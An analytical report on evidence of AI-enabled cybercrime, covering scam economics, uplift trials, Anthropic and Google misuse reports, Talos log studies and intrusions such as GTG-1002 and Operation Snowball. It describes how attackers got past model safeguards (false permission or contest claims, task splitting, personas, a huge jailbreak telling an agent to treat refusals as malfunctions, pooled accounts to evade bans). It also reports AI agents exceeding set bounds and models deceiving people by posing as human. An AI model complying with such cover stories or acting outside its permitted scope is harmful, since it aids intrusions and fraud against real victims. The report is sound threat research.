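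Suppose a message costs five cents and one in 20 gets through, so each delivered message costs a dollar. If one person in 50 who replies ends up paying the $2,000, and the people who launder the money keep half, an average reply is worth $20. If the conversation takes $5 of somebody's time, the attacker clears $15 a reply and needs a reply to one delivered message in 15 to break even. That rate, nearly 7%, is hard to achieve. If the conversation takes more than $20 of somebody's time, the attacker loses money on the average reply even if the messages are free.

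Once writing takes little effort, most of a fraudster's work is handling the replies, so a model that can hold the conversation may be worth more than one that writes the first email. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested how well an AI could do the slow trust-building used in romance scams. Twenty-two volunteers each spent a week texting two strangers, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the AI and four for the human. The volunteers also trusted the AI more.

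The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it would against experienced scammers, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training and no experience of fraud. The AI and the human partners also recommended different apps. But the volunteers sent most of their messages to the AI and described it as attentive and a good listener, and a tired worker handling dozens of victims would struggle to be as attentive.

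Gressel and colleagues also interviewed people from inside Southeast Asia's scam compounds. From late 2024 onwards, they asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly for ordinary tasks like polishing and translating messages and drafting replies. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Senior staff still ran the final stage, when the victim hands over large sums, because the gangs thought it too important to risk. Cost was the main barrier to automating the rest. Many of the workers are trafficking victims, and insiders said their forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

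### Who is still watching

Guenther's "little oversight" could mean at least two things. One is that the attacker no longer has to check the model's work. Heiding and colleagues found that correcting an email took a person under three minutes and made no clear difference to the click rate, so an attacker would lose very little by not checking. One person could then run a large campaign, even if the model had no safeguards to break.

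Whether anyone is watching the attacker depends on where the model runs. The provider has no oversight of a downloaded model. A criminal who jailbreaks a commercial chatbot still faces account monitoring, which can reveal that one user has researched hundreds of strangers and written to each of them. But in Gressel and colleagues' tests, three widely used moderation filters flagged none of the romance-scam conversations, because each friendly message is harmless on its own. A single instruction also made the commercial models pose as human.

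Other people can still notice a phishing attack. Bethany and colleagues report that the university withdrew 40,944 phishing emails over 90 days after they had reached people's inboxes. Staff can report suspicious messages, although Francia and colleagues found that as emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click were less likely to report them and more likely just to delete them. Security teams might then get fewer warnings about the most dangerous messages. Banks can also block payments to scammers. An 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's trial told them he had nearly lost money in a real scam shortly before, but his bank had declined the payment.

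### Can a model turn a beginner into a hacker?

Hacking is a harder test of a model's usefulness than phishing, because a bad phishing email may still fool someone but a broken exploit does nothing. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people, from novices to technical users, attempted three complete attacks on practice systems. Half of them could use leading models of 2025, with the safeguards on.

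Access to AI made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed an attack. Completion of the easiest of the three attacks was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical users. Almost nobody finished the other two, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first few questions, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue.

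RAND's groups were fairly small after it divided 157 people by skill and by access to AI, so a real gain of 18 points could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The safeguards may also have reduced the gain. Half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals clearly slowed people down, but the results don't show how much better the same people would have done without them, because RAND had no group with an unguarded model.

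The result was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, using Anthropic's publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge, taking under an hour on each, for less than $20 in total. People in the first trial had worked for up to eight hours. The researchers used plain requests that contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck. As recently as February 2024, DFRLab had seen no evidence that a language model could complete several phases of an attack without human help.

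No novices took part in the second test, so RAND is inferring that they could do the same. That inference is fairly safe for practice systems, since there was so little left for a person to do. People got help with the hacking exercises by asking for it, without a jailbreak. Students and professionals make such dual-use requests every day.

RAND's two results are easier to reconcile given how fast models were improving. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled in length every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, task length would roughly triple in eight months, which is about the gap between the newest models in the first trial and the test with agents. An uplift trial takes months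 to run and publish, so its results usually apply to models that attackers have already stopped using.

### Help for people who already know how

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a trial without safeguards. They paired 40 people by their penetration-testing experience and gave one person in each pair an AI agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network. The researchers chose a DeepSeek model partly because it seldom refused this kind of work, so nobody had to jailbreak it.

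People with the agent scored an average of 66 points for the weaknesses they found, against 27 for those without. More importantly, they got further into the network. All 40 people got into the outer, internet-facing part, but 13 of the 20 with AI found weaknesses in the internal systems behind it, compared with three of the 20 without. The agent working alone scored 76, above the average for people using it, but never reached the internal systems. It seems to have needed a person to redirect it. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

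Supervising the agent did not keep people within the rules. The researchers had told everyone which systems were out of bounds, but participants with AI took 505 actions against those systems, compared with eight by participants without it. Four people were responsible for 87% of the 505, but 15 of the 20 AI users took at least one such action. Attacking forbidden systems could get an honest tester into serious trouble. Criminals are already acting without permission, but an agent that scans the wrong systems might alert their defenders.

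*Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a three-day hacking contest that Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran with 1,078 teams, of which 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams did much better with AI, but less skilled teams did worse with it, in contrast to RAND's figures on novices. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in many ways.

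The difficulty of the task may explain some of the disagreement over whether novices or experts gain more. On easy tasks, experts mostly succeed without help, so novices have more room to improve. On hard tasks, experts gain more because they can tell when the model has gone wrong, which novices can't. This would fit both the RAND trial and what happened to Marcus Hutchins, who got broken malware when he posed as a beginner. But the explanation assumes that a person has to supervise the work. As agents become able to finish harder tasks alone, novices can use them to do those tasks too, and RAND's second test suggests that by April 2026 these already included complete attacks on undefended systems.

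### From practice networks to real victims

Laboratory results can overestimate or underestimate real crime, and there is no simple correction. Sperisen and colleagues stress that their targets were passive and that AI may help defenders too. Real networks usually have someone defending them, and real criminals risk arrest and have to launder money, which nobody in these trials did. However, the volunteers had only a few hours and limited motivation, while a criminal can spend weeks on one target and try thousands of others if that attack fails.

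Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI motivates novices as well as teaching them. If so, more novices may attempt real attacks. But a supervised exercise with volunteers can't measure how many other people would commit a crime.

None of these trials isolates the effect of jailbreaking. RAND compared people without AI to people using models with safeguards, and Yu and colleagues compared people without AI to people using a different model that rarely refused. Subtracting one result from the other wouldn't isolate the effect either, because the tasks, participants and models all differed. The evidence that AI helps attackers is now much stronger than the evidence that they need a jailbreak to get that help.

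## What providers' misuse records show

Providers have records of the conversations, so they can check what an attacker asked for, whether the model refused and what the attacker tried next. They publish statistics and selected cases, mostly about accounts they have already banned, but rarely the conversations themselves.

### How an account ends up in a published report

Detection usually begins with software. Google relies on classifiers and protections built into its Gemini models, and disables accounts it finds to be malicious. Anthropic's automated safeguards catch some accounts, and its threat intelligence team finds others. Analysts then work out what the user was trying to do. They can compare the conversation with outside evidence, such as a server address they already associate with a known group of attackers.

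Attackers sometimes reveal information that helps providers stop them. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the Iranian state-backed group Muddy Water had asked Gemini for help with a script containing the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. These details helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. Google also disabled the group's accounts and used the case to strengthen its classifiers and the model.

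Attackers can be missing from providers' misuse records for several reasons. Someone who runs a model privately never appears in them. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* describes a China-linked espionage group that ran an open-weight model inside its victims' cloud systems, where no AI company was monitoring it. Other attackers use a provider's model but word their requests so innocuously that they aren't flagged. Even when a provider bans an account, it may know too little about the user to write up the case, or may prefer not to publish it.

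The published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and groups that analysts were already following. Jailbreaks that look like legitimate work are the most likely to be missing. The cases are good evidence of what some attackers do, but not of how often they do it.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose these from a larger number of accounts banned that year because these had enough detail to match each user's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They summarised each account's activity and extracted 13,873 observed actions from the summaries. These actions covered 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's broad categories, from scouting a target to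 damaging it.

Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, nearly always malware, and about 65% used it to disguise code or files. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or moving from one computer to others inside a network. The 6.5% may understate what these people went on to do with other tools, because anyone Anthropic banned while they were still writing malware could not use the same account inside a victim's network.

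The typical account used Claude for 16 different techniques. Guru and colleagues write that five years ago such a range might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation. But they had selected accounts with detailed records, which would exclude most people who asked one harmful question and left. The selection may also have favoured users of Claude Code, who made up four-fifths of the accounts, because an agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a chatbot that only gives advice.

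The study doesn't report how many of the 832 users met a refusal or got past one, which leaves a large gap in what it can show about jailbreaking. Developing malware breaks Anthropic's rules, but the 69% is not a count of jailbreaks. The researchers' examples include tools for managing accounts automatically, which a model might write for anyone who asked. For at least part of the year, Claude also lacked the real-time cyber filters that Anthropic has since added to its most capable models, so some users may have had less to get around.

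### What the risk score measures

Anthropic scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding together components for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Multiplication makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks one of these factors fails. Anthropic used addition because it wanted to identify users who deserved attention, including those for whom some of the information was missing or unclear.

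Suppose a beginner with no bad intentions experiments with a coding agent and ends up with a program that can spread by itself from one computer to another. The case might score 0 for intent, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.9 for potential impact. Multiplying these scores gives zero, even though a provider would certainly want to know that its model had helped create such a program. Averaging them gives 0.6, or 60 out of 100. Guru and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they chose addition, though the numbers and equal weights here are invented.

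A high score doesn't mean anyone was harmed, because a user who builds working malware and never releases it can still score highly. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Technical skill was a weak guide to the rest of the score (r = 0.28, or about 8% of the variation), and the number of techniques an account used was no better. The espionage campaign GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because the attackers had Claude carry out much of the operation instead of just advising them.

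### Why a rising share is not a rising number

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, random variation would seldom produce a gap of more than seven percentage points, so this 23-point rise is too large to attribute to chance.

The share of documented accounts rated medium risk or above can rise without an increase in the number of dangerous users. Suppose a provider documents 200 accounts in one half-year and rates 66 of them (33%) medium risk or above. In the next half-year, it documents 100 accounts and rates 56 of them (56%) medium risk or above. The share has risen, but there are ten fewer risky accounts.

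Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI for cyber operations is growing, but they support this with percentages and don't say how many accounts came from each half of the study period. Based on their totals, the number of riskier accounts rose if more than about 311 of the 832 accounts came from the second half. That is quite plausible, but it would only be a rise in the cases Anthropic documented.

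Anthropic acknowledges better detection may have contributed to the increase. If investigators get better at spotting serious cases, the share of cases recorded as serious goes up even if the users are the same. Better models may also have contributed. The score includes the model's contribution, so an identical request could score higher in 2026 than in 2025 because Claude gave a more useful answer. That would be a real increase in danger, but it wouldn't mean people had got better at jailbreaking.

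There is also some evidence that the users' behaviour changed. In the second half, account discovery (listing the user accounts on a system) rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data out of a network rose by 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. An attacker usually needs to be inside a network to list its accounts, so more of these people may have been using Claude during live break-ins. The changes are small, though, and Guru and colleagues call the shift "subtle".

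### From "productivity" to "autonomous attacks"

Google has described attackers' use of AI in a series of reports since January 2025. The reports draw on what Google sees in Gemini, its tracking of hacking groups, and break-ins investigated by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Their language has become much stronger, but each report contains an important qualification.

| Report | How Google described attackers' use of AI | Qualification |
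|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Gains in productivity | No novel capabilities |
| November 2025 | A "new operational phase", with malware that queries a model while it runs | Some of this malware was experimental |
| February 2026 | Gains in productivity when scouting targets, deceiving people and writing malware | No "breakthrough capabilities" among state-backed groups |
| May 2026 | A transition from "nascent" to "industrial-scale" use | Research and troubleshooting were still the most common uses |
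| September 2026 | A move from simple prompting to agents that handle several stages of an attack | No fully automated attacks on real targets using newly discovered flaws |
| November 2026 | "The era of autonomous attacks has arrived" | Attackers mostly exploit known flaws that nobody has fixed |

Attackers' use of AI has advanced less steadily than the headlines suggest. In November 2025, Google announced that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains, but three months later its Threat Intelligence Group was again writing mainly about productivity. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed "the vast majority of successful intrusions" to basic human and organisational failures. Mandiant's assessment is compatible with the threat reports, since it describes the typical break-in and they concentrate on what is new.

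In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group used the word "nascent" to describe AI-enabled attacks in general, not jailbreaking specifically. Its evidence for "industrial-scale" use included a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test code for exploiting them. Other groups had automated the opening of accounts. This use is organised and well beyond what an amateur would do. But Google published no totals for accounts, requests or victims that could be compared with an earlier date, so these descriptions don't establish a growth rate.

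The same report included the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first. Google was highly confident that a model had helped, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, but it didn't think the model was Gemini. The code's style may show that a model wrote it, but not whether the model refused at first.

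Google Threat Intelligence Group titled its September report *From Prompting to Autonomy*. One of its main examples was a financially motivated attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of instructions for AI agents to collect passwords and access keys from other organisations. The attacker stole thousands of them, CyberInsider reports. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026), the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign in less than six hours. Google considered the speed new, but not the hacking techniques. Neither article mentions a jailbreak.

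The November report centred on a system called exploit_agent, which Google found on an exposed server. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the system analysed software updates to learn which flaws they fixed, then built attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. This is consistent with September's statement that Google had seen no fully automated zero-day attacks, because exploit_agent worked from flaws that updates had already fixed. An update gives the attacker a large clue about where the flaw is, so finding an unknown flaw is generally harder.

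The word "autonomous" also needs care, because people are still involved in these attacks. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator. Google also had a commercial interest, since its announcement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes its own AI defence service alongside the warning.

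### Jailbreaks that worked, failed or weren't needed

The clearest jailbreak in these reports relied on a simple lie. A China-linked group asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into, and Gemini declined. When the group claimed to be in a hacking competition, Gemini gave it information it could use to exploit the system. The group then used the same story to get help with phishing, exploits and web shells (small programs that let an intruder control a web server). Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that the questions would have been harmless coming from a real contestant.

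In this case, unlike most others, there is evidence of a refusal, a way around it and useful help afterwards. There is still no evidence of whether the jailbreak led to harm. Google did not say what the group managed to do with the answers, and the group had broken into the system before Gemini refused.

Muddy Water also met refusals. Google says the group's members claimed to be students working on a final project, or people writing a paper on cybersecurity, to get around the safeguards. It is less clear how much forbidden help they got.

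The February report describes another China-based group, UNC795, that used Gemini several days a week to fix its code and do research. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that Gemini did not comply when UNC795 tried to create prohibited tools. UNC795 still used Gemini to build an AI tool for checking code, which could help it find flaws.

Google uses the word "jailbreaking" rather loosely. In May it described "persona-driven jailbreaking attempts" in which the group UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and asked it to look for flaws in devices such as routers. Google did not report that Gemini had first refused a plainer request, so the persona may have been just a false introduction to a dual-use request. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) repeats the phrase in September but appears to summarise the May report, so it shouldn't count as a second observation.

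In the May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers had not yet achieved "breakthrough capabilities to bypass the core security logic" of the most advanced models. The statement comes from a passage about attacks on AI software, such as malicious add-ons for AI agents, though it is easy to misread as a verdict on jailbreaking. Google had already reported that a modest cover story, such as a false job title, could get useful help out of Gemini, so attackers may not need a breakthrough.

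Some attackers avoided the need for a jailbreak. Malware called HONESTCUE sent Gemini prompts for small pieces of code that looked harmless, then used the code to download and run other malware. Google thought it unlikely that anyone would consider the prompts malicious without knowing what the code was for. APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used malware against Ukraine that queried an open-weight model for commands to collect system information and copy documents. The malware reached the model through the platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access. Google described no jailbreak in this case, which it called its first sighting of malware querying a language model in a live operation.

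In another case, starting in early December 2025, criminals did get past the safeguards of several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Gemini. They gave the chatbots a harmful command and got them to present it as the solution in realistic instructions for fixing common computer problems. They then advertised links to the saved conversations, hoping that people would trust the instructions and run the command, which installed malware that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

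Google says these criminals bypassed safety guardrails, so this seems to be a jailbreak used in real attacks. But they had already written the harmful command themselves, and they got a convincing explanation and a page on a trusted website from the chatbots, not hacking skill. Google did not say how many victims there were.

### How attackers survive bans

Some attackers prepare for account bans. The May report describes a China-linked group, UNC6201, that tried to use a program that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another, UNC5673, used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so the group can keep working if a provider bans one of them.

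Pooling also makes the records harder to interpret. Guru and colleagues treat each of their 832 accounts as one "actor", but one person may have held several accounts or shared one with others. If attackers respond to bans by opening more accounts, a provider could record more banned accounts each year even if the number of attackers stayed the same. The records are even harder to interpret when a pool is spread across three companies, because each company receives only part of the conversation.

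Others use someone else's account. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that average underground prices for AI-related accounts more than doubled in 2026 and that, according to Google, demand had risen sharply. Bans may have made working accounts scarcer, or better models may have made them more valuable, but we can't tell which from the price alone. In one break-in, the intruder switched on AI services inside the victim's cloud account and requested more computing power.

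### How complicated ordinary jailbreaks are

Public collections of conversations avoid some of the selection in providers' reports because company investigators did not choose the conversations. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian gathered about 2.2 million conversations from six of these collections for *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025). Some came from general chatbot users, and others from events at the DEF CON hacking conference or a website that invited people to share their "wildest ChatGPT conversations". The researchers analysed a sample of 103,981, chosen to include many attempted jailbreaks.

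They used software that scores how toxic a text is. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model wrote something toxic, and as a failed one if only the user did. By this measure, the full collection contained 36,288 successes and 73,941 failures, together about 5% of all conversations.

The researchers then compared the users' messages on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and how easily a small language model could predict the text. Jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations, with negligible differences in 33 of 36 comparisons. The largest difference was in length, but a randomly chosen message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than an ordinary one only about 60% of the time.

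Creo and colleagues conclude that human jailbreaks have a practical limit on their sophistication, and that this undermines the idea of an escalating arms race. Such a limit fits Google's cases, in which state-backed groups used cover stories that anyone could have invented, but even a simple jailbreak can take weeks to discover.

The evidence against an arms race is weaker, because only one of the collections covered a long enough period to show a trend. There, the toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute this drop to updates to OpenAI's models. However, the collection covers early chatbots, and by July 2026 the Cambridge researchers were finding more elaborate jailbreaks on criminal forums.

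Toxicity is also a poor sign of a hacking request, which is a larger problem for cybersecurity. A count based on toxicity could include a user who swore at a chatbot and got an insult back as a successful jailbreaker. It would probably have recorded a normal conversation when a China-linked group told Gemini it was in a hacking competition.

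## What attackers' own logs and reported intrusions show

Some attackers leave their conversations with a model on a server that anyone can open. Coding agents such as Claude Code save what the user typed and what the agent did in response. When an attacker runs one on a rented or hijacked server, this record is stored with the attack tools, the list of targets and the stolen files. If the attacker misconfigures the server, all of it is exposed on the open internet, where security companies look for such files.

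Attackers' own logs are unusually direct evidence because they can connect a request with its result. Providers and victims usually see only one of the two, but an attacker's exposed server may hold both, along with any refusals.

Attackers who expose their logs by mistake are probably less skilled than average, and they may use cruder jailbreaks. But an attacker's software can also expose the logs. Breached.Company describes a China-based attacker whom Unit 42 discovered in 2026 only because Hermes, an open-source AI agent, accidentally started a web server from its own home folder. This published the attacker's access keys, target lists and logs. As attackers give agents more of their routine work, some skilled attackers may be discovered this way too.

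Exposed logs also overrepresent people who run agents on servers, because people who type into a chatbot's website leave no logs on those servers. Attackers also lie to their models, so investigators can't always tell from a log whether the user was a criminal, a student or a paid tester.

### What Talos found in the logs

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the attackers got the models to comply, usually by simply claiming to have permission. They said they owned the target, were competing in a hacking contest or were looking for flaws under a bug bounty programme, and in many cases they didn't have to provide proof. Talos found no elaborate technical disguises. Some attackers saved the claim in the agent's memory to avoid repeating it every session, and others split a job into pieces that each looked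 harmless.

Talos doesn't say how many attackers it studied or how many requests the models refused, so "most" can't be turned into a success rate. Its analysts also chose examples to show the range of what they found. And a log from Claude Code doesn't prove that Claude wrote the answers, because the program can run on other companies' models. The study is therefore compatible with the tests in which Fable 5.1's filters stopped nearly all hacking requests. Still, Talos found more than enough cases to show that a one-sentence lie can work.

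Not every such lie was a jailbreak, but one told by the operator of a bulk-mail scheme fairly clearly was, because the model had objected first. The operator had an AI agent build a system to check which of tens of millions of old email addresses still worked by sending them real messages, disguised as account updates from a dormant social network called Tubely. The model called the plan "phishing-adjacent" because many of the recipients had never signed up. The operator then claimed that they had all once been Tubely users. In response, the model concluded that "the ethical question evaporates" and invented an innocent explanation for file names that suggested the addresses came from other companies.

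The lie succeeded, but the system didn't work very well. Its messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began to limit them. The agent spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. It also drafted a marketing campaign for a mobile game, though the logs don't show that anyone sent it. A firmer refusal probably wouldn't have stopped the operation, since bulk-mail software is an ordinary product and the operator could have told the lie at the start or hired a programmer.

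Refusals in these logs often came too late. One operator with little understanding of programming asked for a tool to flood a website with traffic, supposedly to test a home network's defences. The model asked some questions about the target and then wrote the tool. It began to resist only when the conversation turned to the Android televisions the operator was using to send the traffic. Talos thought the operator already had these televisions, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* describes the operator as "eventually controlling" nearly 2,000 of them, which suggests that the AI-written tool captured them. The late refusals still helped, because the operator had to argue with the model over every repair.

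A Spanish-speaking attacker carried out a serious AI-enabled attack after failing to jailbreak a model. The attacker built a permanent AI agent with the persona of a criminal hacker and aimed it at small apps that run inside Telegram, some of which handle cryptocurrency. After trying at length to persuade the first model, the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which complied. In at least one case, the agent copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

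Refusals could vary from session to session, even for the same person. A Brazilian Portuguese speaker left records of 64 security testing sessions. In some, the model refused to make a fake form for stealing passwords or to run an exploit against a live website without written permission. In others, a short claim such as "it's my own site" was enough to get its help. The agent then tried about 1.9 million passwords on one site, and none worked. Talos could not tell whether the person was a criminal. Some files looked like legitimate consulting work, but the person also tested passwords on shared equipment after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target.

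Another operator's logs contain more than 4,200 actions by an agent, aimed largely at live camera services. The Chinese-speaking user got the agent to attempt the work by repeatedly describing it as a hacking contest. The agent found recordings that anyone could reach without an account, some of them nearly a day long, and wrote software to play and save them. When the user asked it to take over a server completely, it tried repeatedly and failed.

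### Password theft, coin mining and skill

The most industrial operation in the study is weak evidence about jailbreaking, because Talos recovered none of the attacker's conversations with the AI. A French-speaking attacker used AI to turn public research on a known flaw in web software into a system that broke into servers and collected passwords, access keys and source code. The input list held 9,180 hosts, and the output contained data from 54 of them, or 0.6%. Such a low hit rate can still be profitable, since scanning one more server costs almost nothing. The true number of victims may be higher, because the attacker mentioned an earlier 286-gigabyte set of results in their notes.

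Talos did recover the attacker's standing instructions for the agent, including a list of 121 types of command it could run without asking. The list only stops the program from pausing for its own user's approval and doesn't affect what the provider allows. The attack was AI-enabled, but without the conversation, nobody can tell whether the model ever refused or whether the attacker used a jailbreak.

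Even AI's role in an attack can be doubtful. Another attacker mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers, with up to 582 connected at once, and received payments. The attacker used AI heavily to manage servers, but nothing in the recovered conversations shows that AI helped create or spread the mining tools, and the attacker got in by trying blank, default and weak passwords. Counting every criminal with a chat log as an AI-enabled attacker would wrongly include this operation.

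Talos concluded that how much attackers gained from AI depended largely on the skill they already had. At the high end, a toolkit called Hephaestus divided each campaign among more than a dozen specialised agents so that none had the whole plan. It ran unattended and broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, with little or no sign that a model ever refused. The least skilled attackers asked an agent to find critical bugs without knowing where it should look, and complained about the results.

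That conclusion seems right, although Talos judged people's skill and their results from the same files, so its method produces some of the link between them. The useful skill was sometimes something other than programming. The bulk-mail operator knew a lot about how email providers treat large senders, and the password thief was better at running an intrusion than at writing the software for it. In both cases AI supplied most of the programming. A person with half of the necessary expertise may gain more from a model than either a beginner or an all-round expert does.

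### The intrusions Anthropic reported in 2025

Anthropic's two best-known cases come from its own records, so they don't depend on an attacker leaving a server open. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 had used Claude Code in a data theft and extortion campaign. The criminal used it to scout networks, collect passwords and help with break-ins. Anthropic said the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. That wording leaves unclear how many of them lost data.

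The espionage campaign GTG-1002, which later got the maximum score on Anthropic's risk scale, became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who manipulated Claude into carrying out intrusions with minimal human oversight. Anthropic had detected the suspicious activity in September, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

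The attackers got past the safeguards by hiding the purpose of the work. According to Cyberoo, a security company, the attackers split the work into a sequence of small, separate tasks for Claude. Anthropic reports that they also pretended to be employees of a legitimate security company testing defences. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. They had also built code, which Guru and colleagues call scaffolding, that connected Claude to open-source hacking tools and let it move from one stage of an attack to the next. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

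Paraben, a digital forensics company, repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude ran 80–90% of the campaign. The figure shows how much labour the group saved, but not how much expertise it still needed. An agent that sends thousands of routine requests will account for most of the activity in almost any operation, and the few decisions left to people may be the hardest ones.

Some security researchers doubted the whole account. They complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as server addresses, that would let other defenders look for the campaign in their own records. That complaint is still a good one, because Anthropic did not name the victims, and outsiders cannot check how many there were or what they lost. Later evidence has weakened the researchers' other objection, that it was strange for spies to get so much more out of Claude than honest users did. Several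 security companies have since recovered transcripts in which agents did the same kind of work, and RAND has watched publicly available models complete whole practice attacks. Anthropic also admitted that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, which a company trying only to advertise its model's power would have been tempted to leave out.

Without the disguise, Claude would probably have refused to break into a government network, so the jailbreak seems to have been necessary for this version of the campaign. But a state-backed group that could build its own scaffolding could probably have carried out the espionage without a jailbreak, by employing people to use the same open-source tools, though more slowly and against fewer targets at a time.

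### Intrusions reported in 2026

In May 2026, Trend Micro found the exposed files of a solo attacker who used AI to run influence operations on Telegram and break into websites. The attacker bypassed safeguards by using jailbreaks and by writing in languages other than English, in which models refused less consistently. The attacker cracked 29 administrator accounts on WordPress sites, infiltrated one company and emptied one cryptocurrency wallet. Trend Micro concluded that AI had made the operation bigger without guaranteeing much success. In October, Unit 42's *Next Exploit Opportunities* (2026) described an attacker who bypassed AI safety controls while stealing passwords, planning telephone fraud and copying databases.

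The attacks on South Korean banks did more public damage. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), an attacker broke into several of the country's financial institutions between late September and early October 2026, prompting investigations. The breaches exposed customers' personal data and card information, and some systems went down. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traces the campaign to an attacker who used ARTEX, a Chinese penetration-testing tool built around a language model. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026) reports that the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China.

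The recovered files leave Claude's role in the attack on the South Korean banks less clear than some headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike's finding that ARTEX ran mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The attacker also used Claude Code, but at least some of those sessions ran on models from Zhipu AI and xAI. CrowdStrike thought the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller, so an account ban might have affected the wrong customer.

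None of these accounts describes a jailbreak. The attacker may have used one, or ARTEX's requests may have looked enough like normal security testing for the models to comply. There is no evidence that a safeguard ever got in the way, so we can't conclude that better safeguards would have stopped the attack.

Jailbreaking was much more visible in Operation Snowball. On 8 November 2026, Malbear Labs published its findings on an AI agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear had found the attacker's working folder during a routine search for exposed files. The folder held more than 70 transcripts and the agent's own reports, according to *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026).

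The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash. Its standing instructions included a jailbreak of about 78,000 characters (roughly 13,000 words), with an order to treat any refusal as a malfunction. The human operator wrote short messages in Chinese, often just to tell the agent to continue or stop. The operator also chose which part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits and asked about flaws the agent had listed. When security software blocked one of its methods, the agent found another without waiting for advice.

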